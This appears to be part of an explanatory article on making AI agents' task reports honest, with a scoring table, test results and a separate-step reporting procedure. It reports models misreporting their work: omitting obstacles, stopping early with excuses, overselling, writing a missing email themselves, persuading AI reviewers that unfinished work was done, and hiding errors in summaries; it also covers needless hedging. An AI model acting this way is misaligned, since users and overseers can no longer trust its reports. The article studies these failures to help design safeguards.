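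OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions. A company that builds its own agent on the same models can't assume it will get this benefit and may have to write similar instructions.

Agents may leave out obstacles, such as a missing file, partly to keep their reports short. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models, and its guide advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise". A required field for obstacles would keep them in the report, however short the prose is.

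Instructions don't always work so well. Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 in various ways to finish its tasks, but it often stopped early anyway, with an excuse. He eventually found approaches that helped a great deal, but they slowed the work and caused other problems. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 computer tasks that were impossible as written, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. The model should have reported the problem, but it sometimes worked around it, for example by writing the missing email itself. It did this less often when instructed not to.

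A company can test its own instructions in the same way by planting faults. It could make the refund tool time out in 100 trial runs, then count how many reports mention the timeout. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, since a newer model can be better at the work but worse at reporting what went wrong, as GPT-6.2 was.

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He was less confident that overselling would improve than that stopping early would. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that even experts find hard to check. An order or a refund is easy to check, because somebody can look it up.

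### When only false "completed" labels are penalised

If a company penalises its agent only for labelling unconfirmed work "completed", the agent can avoid the penalty by hedging about everything. Training will strengthen that habit, because hedging takes less work than checking.

The table compares three ways of scoring a report on one refund. The agent loses 0.1 points for the effort of a lookup, 90% of refunds succeed, and the grader detects every unsupported "completed".

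| What the training scores | No lookup, writes "completed" | No lookup, writes "believed successful" | Looks up the refund and reports what it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for any report of "completed" | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Minus 1 for an unsupported "completed" | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| The same penalty, and minus 0.3 for leaving an effect unconfirmed when a tool could confirm it | −1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

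The agent does best to make an unsupported claim under the first rule and to hedge under the second. Only the third rule makes it worth looking up the refund. That rule doesn't penalize the agent over the email in the order example, because the agent has no tool that could confirm delivery.

The numbers are invented, but a company has to set the same quantities. The lookup remains the best choice as long as the grader notices more than one in ten unsupported claims. If a lookup takes 0.5 points off the score, the agent does better to leave the effect unconfirmed, which may be right for a newsletter. A larger penalty for unconfirmed effects leads to more checking.

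A confidence score doesn't need a second penalty like this, because a proper scoring rule already penalises an agent for reporting 0.5 when it has good reason to report 0.99.

Some tests already count both kinds of error. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions that the model must answer from memory. It gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing if the model declines, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, so it would have looked better on a count of correct answers alone and worse on a count of incorrect ones. Its net score was 0.57, slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

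A model can also learn to admit when it can't know something without learning to check facts it could look up. In another test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the exact command to run a program it had not seen in training. When the model couldn't look up the answer, it never made a confident false claim. In a second version, the user quoted a colleague's slightly wrong example, and the model had tools to check it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the command first and correct itself afterwards, which may be too late if the action is issuing a refund.

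Training a model to hedge too much in its reports may affect how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic believes that training even a narrow behaviour can affect a model's character more broadly. It gives the example of a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn from this rule that it cares more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs. A model trained to write "unconfirmed" beside a cancellation it had just confirmed could learn much the same thing. This is a hypothesis, but it is a reason to penalise needless doubt as well as false certainty.

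### Writing the report in a separate step

A strict format could also make the agent worse at its task. If an agent must fill in fields while it is still deciding what to do, some of its output goes to the form, and an early entry may commit it to a conclusion. A language model writes its output in order, so a label that comes before the evidence can't draw on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. Putting the evidence field before the label avoids this.

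Filling in a small field may barely reduce an agent's task performance. Hathidara's agents completed about as many tasks after he trained them to give accurate scores at every step as they did before. But his untrained agent wrote scores too, so the comparison can't show how the format itself affects performance. A company can measure that effect by running the same tasks with and without the fields and comparing the resulting state.

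The cost to the work disappears if the agent finishes before anyone asks for the form. For the order example, the procedure could be:

1. The agent works without a fixed format. When it stops, it lists the assumptions it made.
2. Software collects the original request, the tool calls and the results.
3. A new model call receives these records and fills in one row for each thing requested. It cites the evidence before it chooses a label.
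4. A program rejects any "completed" that does not cite a lookup made after the action.

The new call should not receive the agent's account of its success. Greenblatt found that agents' write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was finished, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers did better when they knew what to look for, so the new call's instructions should name specific faults, such as timeouts and skipped items. Summaries the agent wrote during the work are risky for the same reason. They might contain instructions to hide errors, like those in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries, and the new call might follow them.

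It may also help not to tell the grader which model did the work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had produced them, but only by 0.1 points out of 10.

A separate step requires another model call, which is expensive when the transcript is long. It can also miss information that never reached the tool records. The transcript shows that the agent sent the email to an old address, but perhaps not that the agent had noticed the record's age and decided to trust it. The agent should therefore list its own assumptions before it stops, and the separate step should set the labels from the records.
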